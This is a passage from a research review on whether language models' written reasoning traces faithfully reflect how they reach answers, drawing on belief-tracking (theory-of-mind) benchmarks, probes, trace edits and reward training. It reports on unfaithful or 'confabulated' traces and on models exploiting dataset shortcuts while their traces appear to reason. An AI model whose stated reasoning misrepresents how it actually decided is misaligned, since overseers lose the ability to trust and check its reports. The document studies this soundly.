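In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the trace, while the earlier steps still supported the old one. The final answer of one model, QwQ-32B, matched the new conclusion only 19.5% of the time on the science questions and 13.4% on easier factual ones. These low rates could mean that the model ignored its trace, or that it relied on the earlier steps over the one sentence that contradicted them.

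### When the model has settled on its answer

A probe reads the network's internal state while the model writes. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues used one on nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, across seven reasoning benchmarks.

Li and colleagues mainly used the "logit lens". A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction of the next word-piece. The logit lens applies that conversion to the earlier layers as well. At the end of each reasoning step, the researchers read off the probability of the correct final answer and treated the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They also recorded whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace yet. Their agreement score is the share of steps at which these two signals match.

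For example, suppose a trace has ten steps, the probability rises above 0.3 at step 3 and stays above it, and the answer first appears in the text at step 9. The signals match at steps 1, 2, 9 and 10, so agreement is 40%. From step 3 to step 8, the model appears to have settled on an answer that has not yet appeared in the text.

Agreement averaged 61.9%. It varied more between benchmarks than between models, and was lowest on ProsQA, a planning task, where the nine models averaged about 27%. They averaged about 75% on the benchmark most like a belief story, which involves tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps.

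Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, was "confabulated steps", where the probability of the answer hardly changes while the trace continues. Replacing the text of steps that fitted only this type changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the trace was cut at one of these steps than at a random step. However, these steps may tend to come late, and a later cut leaves the model more of the trace to use, which weakens the comparison.

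To check that the probe measured something the model used, they removed the component of the internal state that points toward the answer. On ProsQA, this changed whether one 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly in up to 55% of cases. However, they had only 20 cases per setting for models of that size, and they reported the intervention strength with the largest effect.

The 58.0% figure refers to confabulated steps, which the paper describes as steps where the two signals disagree and the probability barely moves, not to traces in which a model decided early. Confabulated steps could include ones where the trace has already stated the answer but the probe still gives it a low probability. Li and colleagues treat commitment at least two steps before the trace states the answer as a separate type, and 85% of confabulated steps occurred without it.

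The probe also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model settles early on a wrong one. Its results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions, are suspicious. Four models had agreement of about 90%, and the other five had 13% to 25%. This split could come from how the models write their answers rather than when they decide.

A model that commits to an answer after the second step of its trace may still have depended on the first two steps, so early commitment, even when correctly detected, does not show that the model did not use its trace.

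### Steps that matter and steps that look important

A reader of a trace might hope to see which steps produced the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September, tested whether this is possible. They defined the importance of a step as its "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = chance of reaching the same final answer after the step − chance of reaching it before the step

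To estimate each chance, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, two similar-looking steps each suggested that there might be an error. The first left the chance unchanged, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. On their main test problems, 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B met this standard. They then asked other language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. Some did better than random guessing, but the best model scored about a ninth of the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score possible given the randomness in the measurements.

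Training a model specifically for this task helped most on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where it reached about half the ceiling, compared with 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a correct answer. A trace can therefore be easy to read without showing which of its steps mattered. The evidence comes from mathematics problems and small models, mostly with their longer "thinking" mode turned off.

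Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because the model was certain to write it or something equivalent. This can happen with belief stories. If a model always solves the milk story, its chance of answering "fridge" is 100% before and after every step, so every step has an advantage of zero, even if the model works out the answer entirely in its trace.

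Larger models and the thinking mode produced more traces whose chance of a correct answer was high from the first step. That chance is measured from continuations that include the rest of the reasoning, so a high value at the start could just mean that the model reliably solves the problem when it writes a trace. The result therefore doesn't establish Du and colleagues' conclusion that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

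### Measuring sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues turned their three conditions for a faithful trace into measurements. For sufficiency, they give the trace *C* to a separate model *q*, without the prompt, and measure how uncertain it is about the answer *A*:

sufficiency measure = H*q*(*A* | *C*)

Lower values are better. Using a separate model tests whether the information is in the text for any reader to find.

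For the other two conditions, they block the model's access to either the prompt *P* or the trace while it answers. They then measure how far the probabilities of the answers move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

direct effect of the prompt = KL( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*) )

necessity of the trace = KL( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) )

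A complete trace should have a small direct effect, and a necessary one should score high on the second measure. Jia and colleagues also calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token, and compare the prompt's share of the total sensitivity with the trace's.

The necessity measure cannot distinguish a model that ignores its trace from one that uses the trace but could reach the same answer without it. In the milk story, suppose a model gives "fridge" a probability of 0.99 with its trace. If it would give "fridge" 0.50 without the trace, the measure is 0.92 bits. If it would give "fridge" 0.95 without the trace, the measure is only 0.04 bits, even though the model may still use the trace when it has one.

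Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models whose answers changed after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 in 54.3%, so the researchers expected Qwen3-8B to look more faithful. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures ranked it as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful. Jia and colleagues conclude that the KL measure is biased. However, acknowledging a hint and depending on a trace may be different properties, and the model that does more of one may do less of the other. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would also produce the expected order half the time.

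They also found that the direct effect of the prompt became unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answer. Capable models are nearly certain about simple belief stories, so the same problem would arise with those stories.

### Harder tasks and conflicting measures

Several of these studies suggest that answers depend more on the trace when the task is hard for the model without one. Lanham and colleagues found the largest effects on AQuA, where accuracy without a trace was only 28%. They also varied the difficulty of addition problems and found that a trace changed the answer less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly all traces on competition mathematics, but in fewer traces on easier problems. They also cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the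 model needs it to perform well.

A model that doesn't use its trace on a five-sentence Sally-Anne story might still depend on it when tracking what five people believe about one another.

Li and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the probe and the trace agreed less where traces improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). The result depends heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The two findings are also compatible, because Li and colleagues measured when the model settled on an answer, whereas the others measured whether the trace affected it. On a hard problem, a model might need only the first few steps of its trace to reach an answer.

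Other disagreements are harder to reconcile.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models depend less on their traces | Lanham and colleagues: a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one on seven of eight sets | Xiong and colleagues: larger models responded to false steps more faithfully |
| Answers depend more on the trace when questions are harder | Lanham and colleagues; Du and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues: most scores were lower on graduate-level science than on easier factual questions |
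| Reinforcement learning on reasoning makes models depend more on their traces | Basu and Chakraborty: o4-mini and two R1 models had some of the highest scores | Xiong and colleagues: a model with this extra training followed edited conclusions less often than the model it came from, by 11 to 32 points |

The results conflict partly because the tests define success differently. Lanham and colleagues treat any change of answer as evidence that the trace mattered, so a model that spots the mistake and still reaches its original answer appears to have ignored the trace. Xiong and colleagues give credit for pointing out the mistake, which larger models may do more often. On the third claim, the studies also classify the models differently. Basu and Chakraborty list a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 as trained by reinforcement learning, while Xiong and colleagues list the R1 model of that size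 as distilled, meaning it learned by imitating a larger model's output.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 15,000 traces to test the stability of methods that classify traces as faithful or unfaithful. Over 80% of the instability in their verdicts came from random seeds, which determine the chance elements of a run, and the rest came from changes such as a new subject or wording. A second run may therefore give a different verdict from the first.

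### What gold beliefs would add

Most of these tests can show that a change to the trace affected the answer, but not whether the answer changed as it should have. Researchers can use gold belief annotations to predict how it should change.

Annotating where a trace states or changes Sally's belief would improve the simpler tests. Researchers could delete the sentence where her belief changes, or cut the trace there, and compare the effect with doing the same at a sentence where her belief stays the same. The annotation would also help with the probe of Li and colleagues, which looks for the first appearance of the answer in the text. In a trace about the milk story, "fridge" usually appears in the first sentence as the milk's location, long before any conclusion about Sally. With the annotation, researchers could look for the first statement of her belief instead.

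The largest improvement would come from editing a single belief. The design below is a proposal that no published study appears to have run on belief traces. The closest precedent is by Xiong and colleagues, who edited the options of science and general-knowledge questions.

Suppose the kitchen has a fridge, a pantry and a cupboard. The milk is in the fridge, Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. Asked where Sally will look, a model writes:

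1. At first, Sally thinks the milk is in the fridge.
2. Sally leaves the kitchen.
3. Anne moves the milk to the pantry.
4. Sally does not see this, so her belief stays the same.
5. Sally will look in the fridge.

The researchers change "fridge" to "cupboard" in line 1, delete line 5, and let the model continue. A program then works out what the edited trace implies. In the edited trace, Sally initially believes that the milk is in the cupboard. Neither her departure nor the unseen move changes that belief, so the answer should now be "cupboard".

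The edit changes Sally's belief to "cupboard" rather than "pantry" because the milk is really in the pantry. If the edit used "pantry" and the model answered "pantry", the model might have followed the edit or just reported the milk's true location. Deleting line 5 stops the model from copying its answer from there.

The result falls into one of four groups:

| Outcome | How the model might continue | Answer |
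|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | Sally will look in the cupboard. | cupboard |
| Keeps the old answer | Sally will look in the fridge. | fridge |
| Openly corrects the edit | Wait, the milk was in the fridge at first, not the cupboard. Sally will look in the fridge. | fridge |
| Other | Sally will look in the pantry. | pantry |

Any interruption might change some answers, so the researchers also need a control edit that preserves the meaning. They could change line 1 to "To begin with, Sally believes the fridge is where the milk is", delete line 5 again, and let the model continue. The effect of the belief edit is then

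net change = share of answers that change after the belief edit − share that change after the meaning-preserving edit

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test makes 200 belief edits. The answer follows the edit in 120 cases and stays the same in 40, the model openly corrects the edit in 30, and the other 10 have some other result. The answer therefore changes in 130 cases (120 + 10), or 65%. If it also changes after 8 of 200 meaning-preserving edits, or 4%, the net change is 61 percentage points. Because verdicts vary so much between runs, each story would need many samples with each kind of edit.

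### Checking that the right belief changed

A model might also answer "cupboard" because the word is unexpected and stands out. Asking several questions about the same edited trace would help rule this out. If the trace also states what Anne thinks Sally believes, the annotation predicts a different pattern for each edit:

| Belief changed to "cupboard" | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Where is the milk? |
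|---|---|---|---|
| None | fridge | fridge | pantry |
| Sally's belief | cupboard | fridge | pantry |
| Anne's belief about Sally | fridge | cupboard | pantry |

A model that answers "cupboard" to all three questions after either edit is reacting to the word rather than tracking whose belief it describes.

Some edits should not change the answer. In the version of the story where Sally comes back and sees the milk in the pantry, her earlier belief no longer matters. If the researchers change that belief to "cupboard" in the trace, the correct answer is still "pantry". A test that only counts changed answers would score a model that gives this answer as ignoring its trace.

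### Why an open correction is not unfaithful

A model that openly corrects the edit gives the same answer as before, so a test that counts only changed answers would score it as ignoring the trace. But the model has checked the edited line against the story and rejected it. Its finished trace contains the false belief, the correction and the answer that follows, so a reader can see why the answer is "fridge". In the invented example, counting open corrections as failures would raise the apparent failure rate from 20% to 35%.

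An open correction does not prove that the answer depends on the trace either. The model might have taken "fridge" directly from the story and written the correction to fit. Researchers could test this by editing the correction and checking whether the answer changes.

Models may not detect most edits to their traces. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models were only slightly able to detect changes to a trace, and did about equally well whether it was their own or another model's. A false statement about a story only a few sentences long should be easier to detect, since the model can check it against the prompt.

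The silent cases, where the model keeps "fridge" without comment, suggest unfaithfulness because the answer contradicts the beliefs in the trace. The model may have answered without using the trace, or it may have corrected the false line without writing the correction. Either way, a reader who relied on the trace would expect the wrong answer. Running the same edits on stories with more characters and deeper nesting would show whether silent cases become rarer when stories are harder to solve without a trace.

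## Models trained to answer belief questions without being graded on their reasoning

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five small models on belief questions, rewarded only their answers, and examined how their reasoning traces changed. Accuracy rose steeply at every size, but the smallest models came to write almost nothing before answering, an effect Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse".

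### A reward that ignores the trace

The five models come from the Qwen2.5 family. Four have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The fifth, 7B-1M, also has 7 billion parameters but accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. The training set had 3,200 questions, with 2,000 generated by the Hi-ToM script and 1,200 taken from ExploreToM. The Hi-ToM questions ranged from plain factual questions to third-order beliefs. Lu and colleagues left out ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions because "yes" is right far more often than "no". They kept all fourth-order questions for testing.

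Each response had to contain a trace and an answer in marked sections, and earned points as follows.

| Response | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format, right answer | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Correct format, wrong answer | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong format | −1 | −2 | −3 |

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Training then made the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward doesn't depend on what the trace contains, but training still changes the trace because it adjusts the whole response. If a certain kind of trace tends to come before right answers, the model will write more traces of that kind, whether or not they are true. The reward puts no consistent pressure on the trace's content if that content has no effect on the answer.

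### Accuracy with and without a trace

For comparison, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on only the correct answers, which taught them to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Fourth order: untrained | Rewarded | Fine-tuned | Hi-ToM: untrained | Rewarded | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.83 | 85.83 | 88.17 | 30.33 | 70.83 | 81.00 |
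| 1.5B | 25.17 | 89.33 | 86.17 | 40.67 | 79.17 | 80.50 |
| 3B | 27.50 | 88.17 | 92.67 | 39.17 | 81.17 | 87.00 |
| 7B | 28.83 | 82.83 | 94.00 | 52.17 | 83.33 | 87.33 |
| 7B-1M | 17.83 | 94.50 | 93.67 | 40.67 | 84.50 | 86.50 |

After training, even the 0.5B model did far better on fourth-order questions than GPT-4o (46.17%) or DeepSeek-V3 (58.67%), two much larger models without this training. Fine-tuning on answers did about as well as training with the reward, and better on Hi-ToM at every model size. With a quarter of the training data, the fine-tuned 0.5B model still answered 80.33% of the fourth-order questions correctly.

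A very small model can therefore learn to answer these questions without writing anything first. The rewarded models may still have used their traces, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. After training, the rewarded models lost less than three points on grade-school mathematics, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell almost to zero, perhaps because they had stopped writing out their working.

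The size of the gains may depend on the set-up. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar form of training on Qwen2.5 models, which reached only 10.0% on Hi-ToM with the 0.5B model and 55.7% with a 14B one. These models had fewer Hi-ToM questions to train on, but that can't fully explain the lower scores, because the 0.5B model scored 1.5% before training, against 30.33% for Lu and colleagues. The prompts or the scoring must also have differed.

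### What the smallest models wrote

On Hi-ToM, the 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. The 7B models' responses stayed about the same length. Lu and colleagues had expected responses to get longer, because similar training had lengthened the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

The paper prints four models' responses to one fourth-order question. Five people are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first, then the others leave one at a time, and some move the tomato before they go. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is, and the correct answer is the red envelope.

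- The 7B-1M model goes through who moved the tomato and who had already left, and answers correctly.
- The 3B model writes three sentences about what Ella last saw, and answers correctly.
- The 1.5B model writes one sentence, which only states a wrong conclusion, and gives that as its answer.
- The 0.5B model's trace reads "reasoning process here", which is the placeholder from its instructions, and its answer is correct.

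The 0.5B model's trace contains no statements about beliefs, so it is clear even without an intervention that its answer didn't come from such statements. The 3B model's response is harder to interpret because its short argument could have produced the answer or merely accompanied it.

The reward includes no bonus for brevity, so the reason the traces shrank is unclear. Small models may make mistakes in long traces and then base their answers on them, which would make responses with fewer steps correct more often. If so, the original traces affected the answers for the worse, and training removed that effect.

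Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, suggest another explanation. They rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. Traces grew and then shrank while accuracy held steady, and the trained models stayed accurate when they turned the traces off. They compare this to a person practising a skill until it no longer takes conscious effort. On this view, a short trace is a sign that the model has learned the task, although what it has learned may be narrow, because accuracy on other kinds of task fell as the traces shrank. They did not test social reasoning.

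### Ratings that complicate the collapse

Lu and colleagues apply the term "reasoning collapse" to all models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. To measure the quality of the reasoning as well as its length, they had GPT-4.1 rate traces on the 600 fourth-order questions for logical coherence and for accuracy about the story. They averaged the two scores and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | After training | Change |
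|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.423 | 0.598 | +0.175 |
| 7B-1M | 0.515 | 0.717 | +0.202 |

By this measure, the 3B model, which supposedly collapsed, improved almost as much as the 7B-1M model, which supposedly learned to reason. Its traces became shorter, but after training they scored higher than those of GPT-4o-mini (0.528). "Collapse" describes the 0.5B and 1.5B models much better, but Lu and colleagues report no ratings for them.

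The ratings may be inflated because the instructions to GPT-4.1 included the correct answer. Most traces led to a wrong answer before training and a right one afterwards. If GPT-4.1 rated traces higher for reaching the right answer, the ratings would have risen even if the reasoning had stayed the same. Comparing only the traces that reached the right answer, before and after training, would help rule this out.

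Ratings and accuracy also diverged across models. DeepSeek-V3 had the best-rated traces (0.826) but answered far fewer questions correctly than the 3B model did after training.

In a second example, from ToMi, the 3B model gives the right answer for a wrong reason. Ava leaves the room, Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle, and the question is where Emily thinks Ava will look. The model correctly answers "basket", and the last belief stated in its trace is also correct and matches that answer. But the reason it gives, that the story mentions no move, contradicts the story.

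### Can another model use the trace?

The second measure is a transfer test. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a fourth-order story, the question and a trace that a trained model had written, then recorded GPT-4o-mini's answer. They repeated the test without the trace's final sentence, which usually states the conclusion.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Story and question only | 30.5 |
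| With the 3B model's trace | 76.17 |
| With the 3B model's trace, conclusion deleted | 55.83 |
| With the 7B-1M model's trace | 91.83 |
| With the 7B-1M model's trace, conclusion deleted | 77.33 |

The traces clearly contain information that helps GPT-4o-mini. Part of that information is probably the answer itself, which can appear in a trace even without the final sentence. In the tomato example, the 7B-1M model writes three times before its conclusion that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope, so a reader could repeat that location without following the argument.

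The test also can't establish that the 7B-1M model relied on its own trace. A model could get "red envelope" straight from the story and then write a clear explanation. The explanation would help GPT-4o-mini, but the first model would have given the same answer without it. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the test roughly measures sufficiency, not necessity.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured separately whether a model depended on its trace and whether the trace was informative. They tested dependence by cutting the trace at every point and checking how far the probability of the model's answer moved from its final value. They tested informativeness by removing the answer from the trace and checking whether GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer with and without the question.

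Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 non-belief tasks with a reward for correct answers. Its answers came to depend less on the reasoning trace on 19 tasks, and the trace became less informative on 17. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. The same pattern appeared in the smallest models trained on belief questions, whose fine-tuned counterparts needed no trace.

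A model's traces can also mislead another model even as its own accuracy improves. Oh and colleagues trained models to write a single if-then rule before answering, such as one linking what a barista believes is in a jug to what she will do with it. The 1.5B model scored 48.9% on Hi-ToM with this format, compared with 32.2% after training with free-form traces. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini rules from the 0.5B and 1.5B models, its accuracy fell, while rules from larger models mostly raised it. They acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether a rule is correct or whether the model uses it.

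### Gains that do not carry over

Lu and colleagues take the 7B-1M model's results as evidence that larger models can learn to track beliefs explicitly. Sarangi and Salam reached a less favourable conclusion about a model of the same size in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (July 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, on each benchmark alone and on every combination of them, which produced seven models. Each benchmark contributed 900 training questions. A right answer earned 1 point and the correct format earned 0.1, and the content of the trace again earned nothing.

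Accuracy rose sharply on the benchmarks used in training, for example from 27.0% to 91.5% on FANToM's yes-or-no questions. But when the same model had to list which characters knew something in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories that none of the models had trained on, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

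Sarangi and Salam also trained models on single orders of belief from Hi-ToM, with the following accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

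Questions about nested beliefs should get harder as the nesting deepens, and for the untrained model they mostly do. After training on first-, second- and third-order questions, the model did best on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. Training only on fourth-order questions nearly halved its accuracy on first-order ones. A model that worked out fourth-order beliefs level by level should easily work out a single level, so Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had exploited patterns in the data.

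The results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who tested their models only on fourth-order questions, Hi-ToM, ToMi and ExploreToM, all of which resemble the training data. In the published version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), Sarangi and Salam add that models sometimes improved on unfamiliar benchmarks, but the gains appeared at unpredictable points in training and did not extend to other benchmarks.

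### A rule that solves fourth-order questions

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed a language model some solved questions, asked it for simple rules that might predict the answers, and tested the rules on other questions. One rule correctly answered 95% of Hi-ToM questions, including 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. Two rules together correctly answered 87% of ExploreToM questions. One is to answer any question about a room with the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other is to answer questions about containers with the last container mentioned.

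Zhong and colleagues describe the Hi-ToM rule loosely, saying that the answer is the object's location when the "outermost agent" leaves. In the examples Lu and colleagues print, the answer is where the object was when any of the people named in the question first left. Of the four people named in the tomato question, Ella left first, when the tomato was in the red envelope.

This rule correctly answers questions such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the milk is. If Sally leaves first, her belief stops changing at that point, and Anne knows this. If Anne leaves first, she misses any later move and assumes that Sally still believes what they both saw. Either way, the answer is where the milk was when the first of them left. The argument extends to longer chains, provided that nobody returns or passes on information. The rule therefore follows from how the stories work, but a model could apply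 it without representing anyone's beliefs.

An even cruder rule ignores the names in the question and gives the object's location when the first person in the story left. Suppose five people leave one by one, each with a 50% chance of moving the object to a new place before leaving, and the question names people at random. The rule would then be right on 39%, 61%, 78% and 90% of questions from first to fourth order. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%. This calculation is new, not a published result, and it leaves out messages between characters and stories in which people return. Still, the similar pattern suggests that the model's answers depended little on whose belief the question was about.

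A model that uses a rule of this kind does not necessarily have an unfaithful trace. In the tomato example, the 7B-1M model never works out what William thinks Benjamin thinks. It writes that Ella left before anything moved, then attributes her belief to the whole chain. This is close to stating the first-exit rule, and it may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The 0.5B model may apply the same rule without writing it down. Dataset regularities can therefore explain both models' high accuracy, but they do not show whether either model used its trace.

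Stories in which the rule fails would be a more direct test. If Ella came back while the other three were still in the room, and they all watched the tomato move to a bathtub, the right answer would change to the bathtub. A model that goes by her first exit would still answer "red envelope".

### Training on stories without an easy rule

Zhong and colleagues flagged four of the eight benchmarks they examined as prone to shortcuts: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. These include all the benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on ExploreToM, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Language model judges rated the logic of its reasoning traces 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after.

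They then trained on OpenToM and ToMATO, where their search had found no simple rule. Here, the trace made a difference.

| Training of the 7B model | OpenToM (%) | ToMATO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.43 | 67.50 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 83.14 | 87.92 |
| Rewarded for answers, no trace | 78.71 | 87.09 |
| Rewarded for answers, with trace | 89.14 | 90.00 |

The last two rows are better evidence than the transfer test for the value of a trace, because they compare the same model and training method with and without one. They don't show whether the model benefits from the particular beliefs in the trace or from the extra computation. Zhong and colleagues also found that in about 15% of the trained model's errors, the reasoning was logically correct but the model chose an option that its own trace didn't support.

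The model trained on OpenToM also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, gaining 2.9 points on ToMATO (to 70.4%) and 9 points on ExploreToM (to 71.0%). This suggests that the failures Sarangi and Salam observed came partly from the training data, not only from the model's size. However, the ToMATO gain is small, and two simple rules can mostly solve ExploreToM.

Another option is to reward the trace as well as the answer. Yu and colleagues added their measures of dependence and informativeness to the reward and improved both without losing accuracy. In models that process images as well as text, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that training for accuracy often made traces less faithful, according to a language-model judge. Giving credit only when a right answer came with a trace that supported it helped keep traces and answers consistent.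 Such a reward would give no credit for the 0.5B model's placeholder, but it could still give full credit for the 3B model's claim that nobody moved the pumpkin, because that claim supports the right answer.

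## Reasoning models on nested beliefs

Large reasoning models learn to write long traces mostly from mathematics and programming, and it is unclear whether this helps them reason about beliefs. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models with four models not trained to write such traces. The reasoning models were not consistently better, and some did far worse on deeply nested questions. Newer models on a harder test show nearly the opposite pattern, so the results depend heavily on how the comparison is made.

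### Nine models on three benchmarks

Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the reasoning model's score before its counterpart's. The Qwen3 models appear on both sides because users can switch their thinking mode on or off.

| Reasoning model | Counterpart | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4o | 74.7 / 60.7 | 81.7 / 82.2 | 81.8 / 79.7 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 54.7 / 60.7 | 79.2 / 82.2 | 80.3 / 79.7 |
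| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9 / 69.4 | 74.9 / 78.2 | 80.1 / 76.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | thinking off | 68.0 / 58.6 | 71.4 / 73.2 | 77.5 / 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | thinking off | 48.1 / 55.8 | 64.8 / 70.5 | 72.9 / 67.4 |

The reasoning model leads in every pair on ToMBench, in two of five pairs on Hi-ToM and in none on ToMATO. Of these benchmarks, only Hi-ToM goes beyond second-order beliefs, and its results by order differ sharply between models.

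| Model | No belief | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |

R1 beats V3 on first-order questions but gets only a third as many fourth-order questions right.

The counterparts sometimes produced traces too, because Hi-ToM asks each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step. In a separate comparison, Gong and colleagues report that V3 scored 66.5% without that instruction and 72.3% with it. The average, 69.4%, is exactly V3's score in the main results. The same holds for Qwen3-32B with thinking off (52.5% and 64.7%, average 58.6%). On Hi-ToM, the main comparison therefore compares long trained-in traces with a mixture of direct answers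 and short prompted traces. R1 still scores more than 11 points below V3's direct answers.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 138 of the 600 duplicated questions have different official answers in their two copies, including 55 of the 120 at fourth order. A model that answers both copies the same way cannot score above 77% at fourth order. This limit applies to both R1 and V3, so it does not explain the gap between them.

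### Longer traces and more errors

OpenAI's reasoning models have a setting for how much effort to spend thinking. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the setting made almost no difference.

R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM mostly came after very long responses, with a large peak at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. This alone is weak evidence that length causes errors, because a hard question can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. The results for different effort settings are more informative because they compare the same questions.

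Gong and colleagues also limited the length of the traces directly by inserting the end-of-thinking marker once a trace passed a set number of tokens (word-pieces), which forced the model to answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, compared with 48.1% with no limit and 55.8% with thinking off. The best limit for Qwen3-32B was 2,000 tokens on Hi-ToM but 1,000 on ToMATO, where the gain was only 1.4 points.

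Because no single limit suited every case, they tried a rule based on the trace itself. Reasoning models often write "wait" before rechecking their work, and under this rule the model had to answer when it was about to write the word for the third time. On Hi-ToM, this raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 from 57.1% to 70.1% and that of Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 55.7%, but Qwen3-32B only rose from 68.0% to 68.2%. On ToMBench, the effects ranged from negligible to slightly harmful.

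The paper's explanation is that intermediate steps can be checked in mathematics, whereas long thinking about minds supposedly lets errors build up until they replace a correct first intuition. Hi-ToM is a poor example of this difference, because a program can check every step of its stories. Early stopping also helps outside theory of mind. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut traces to three-quarters, half or a quarter of their length on general reasoning problems, and found that shorter traces corrected more of the originally wrong answers. Cutting traces also made some right answers wrong, and with only a quarter of the trace, just under half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct.

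### Did the models run out of room?

Truncated responses may be a simpler explanation for these results. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. At four or five characters per token, that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the same range in which R1's errors peak. A response that reaches the limit usually ends before giving an answer, and a benchmark would normally score it as wrong.

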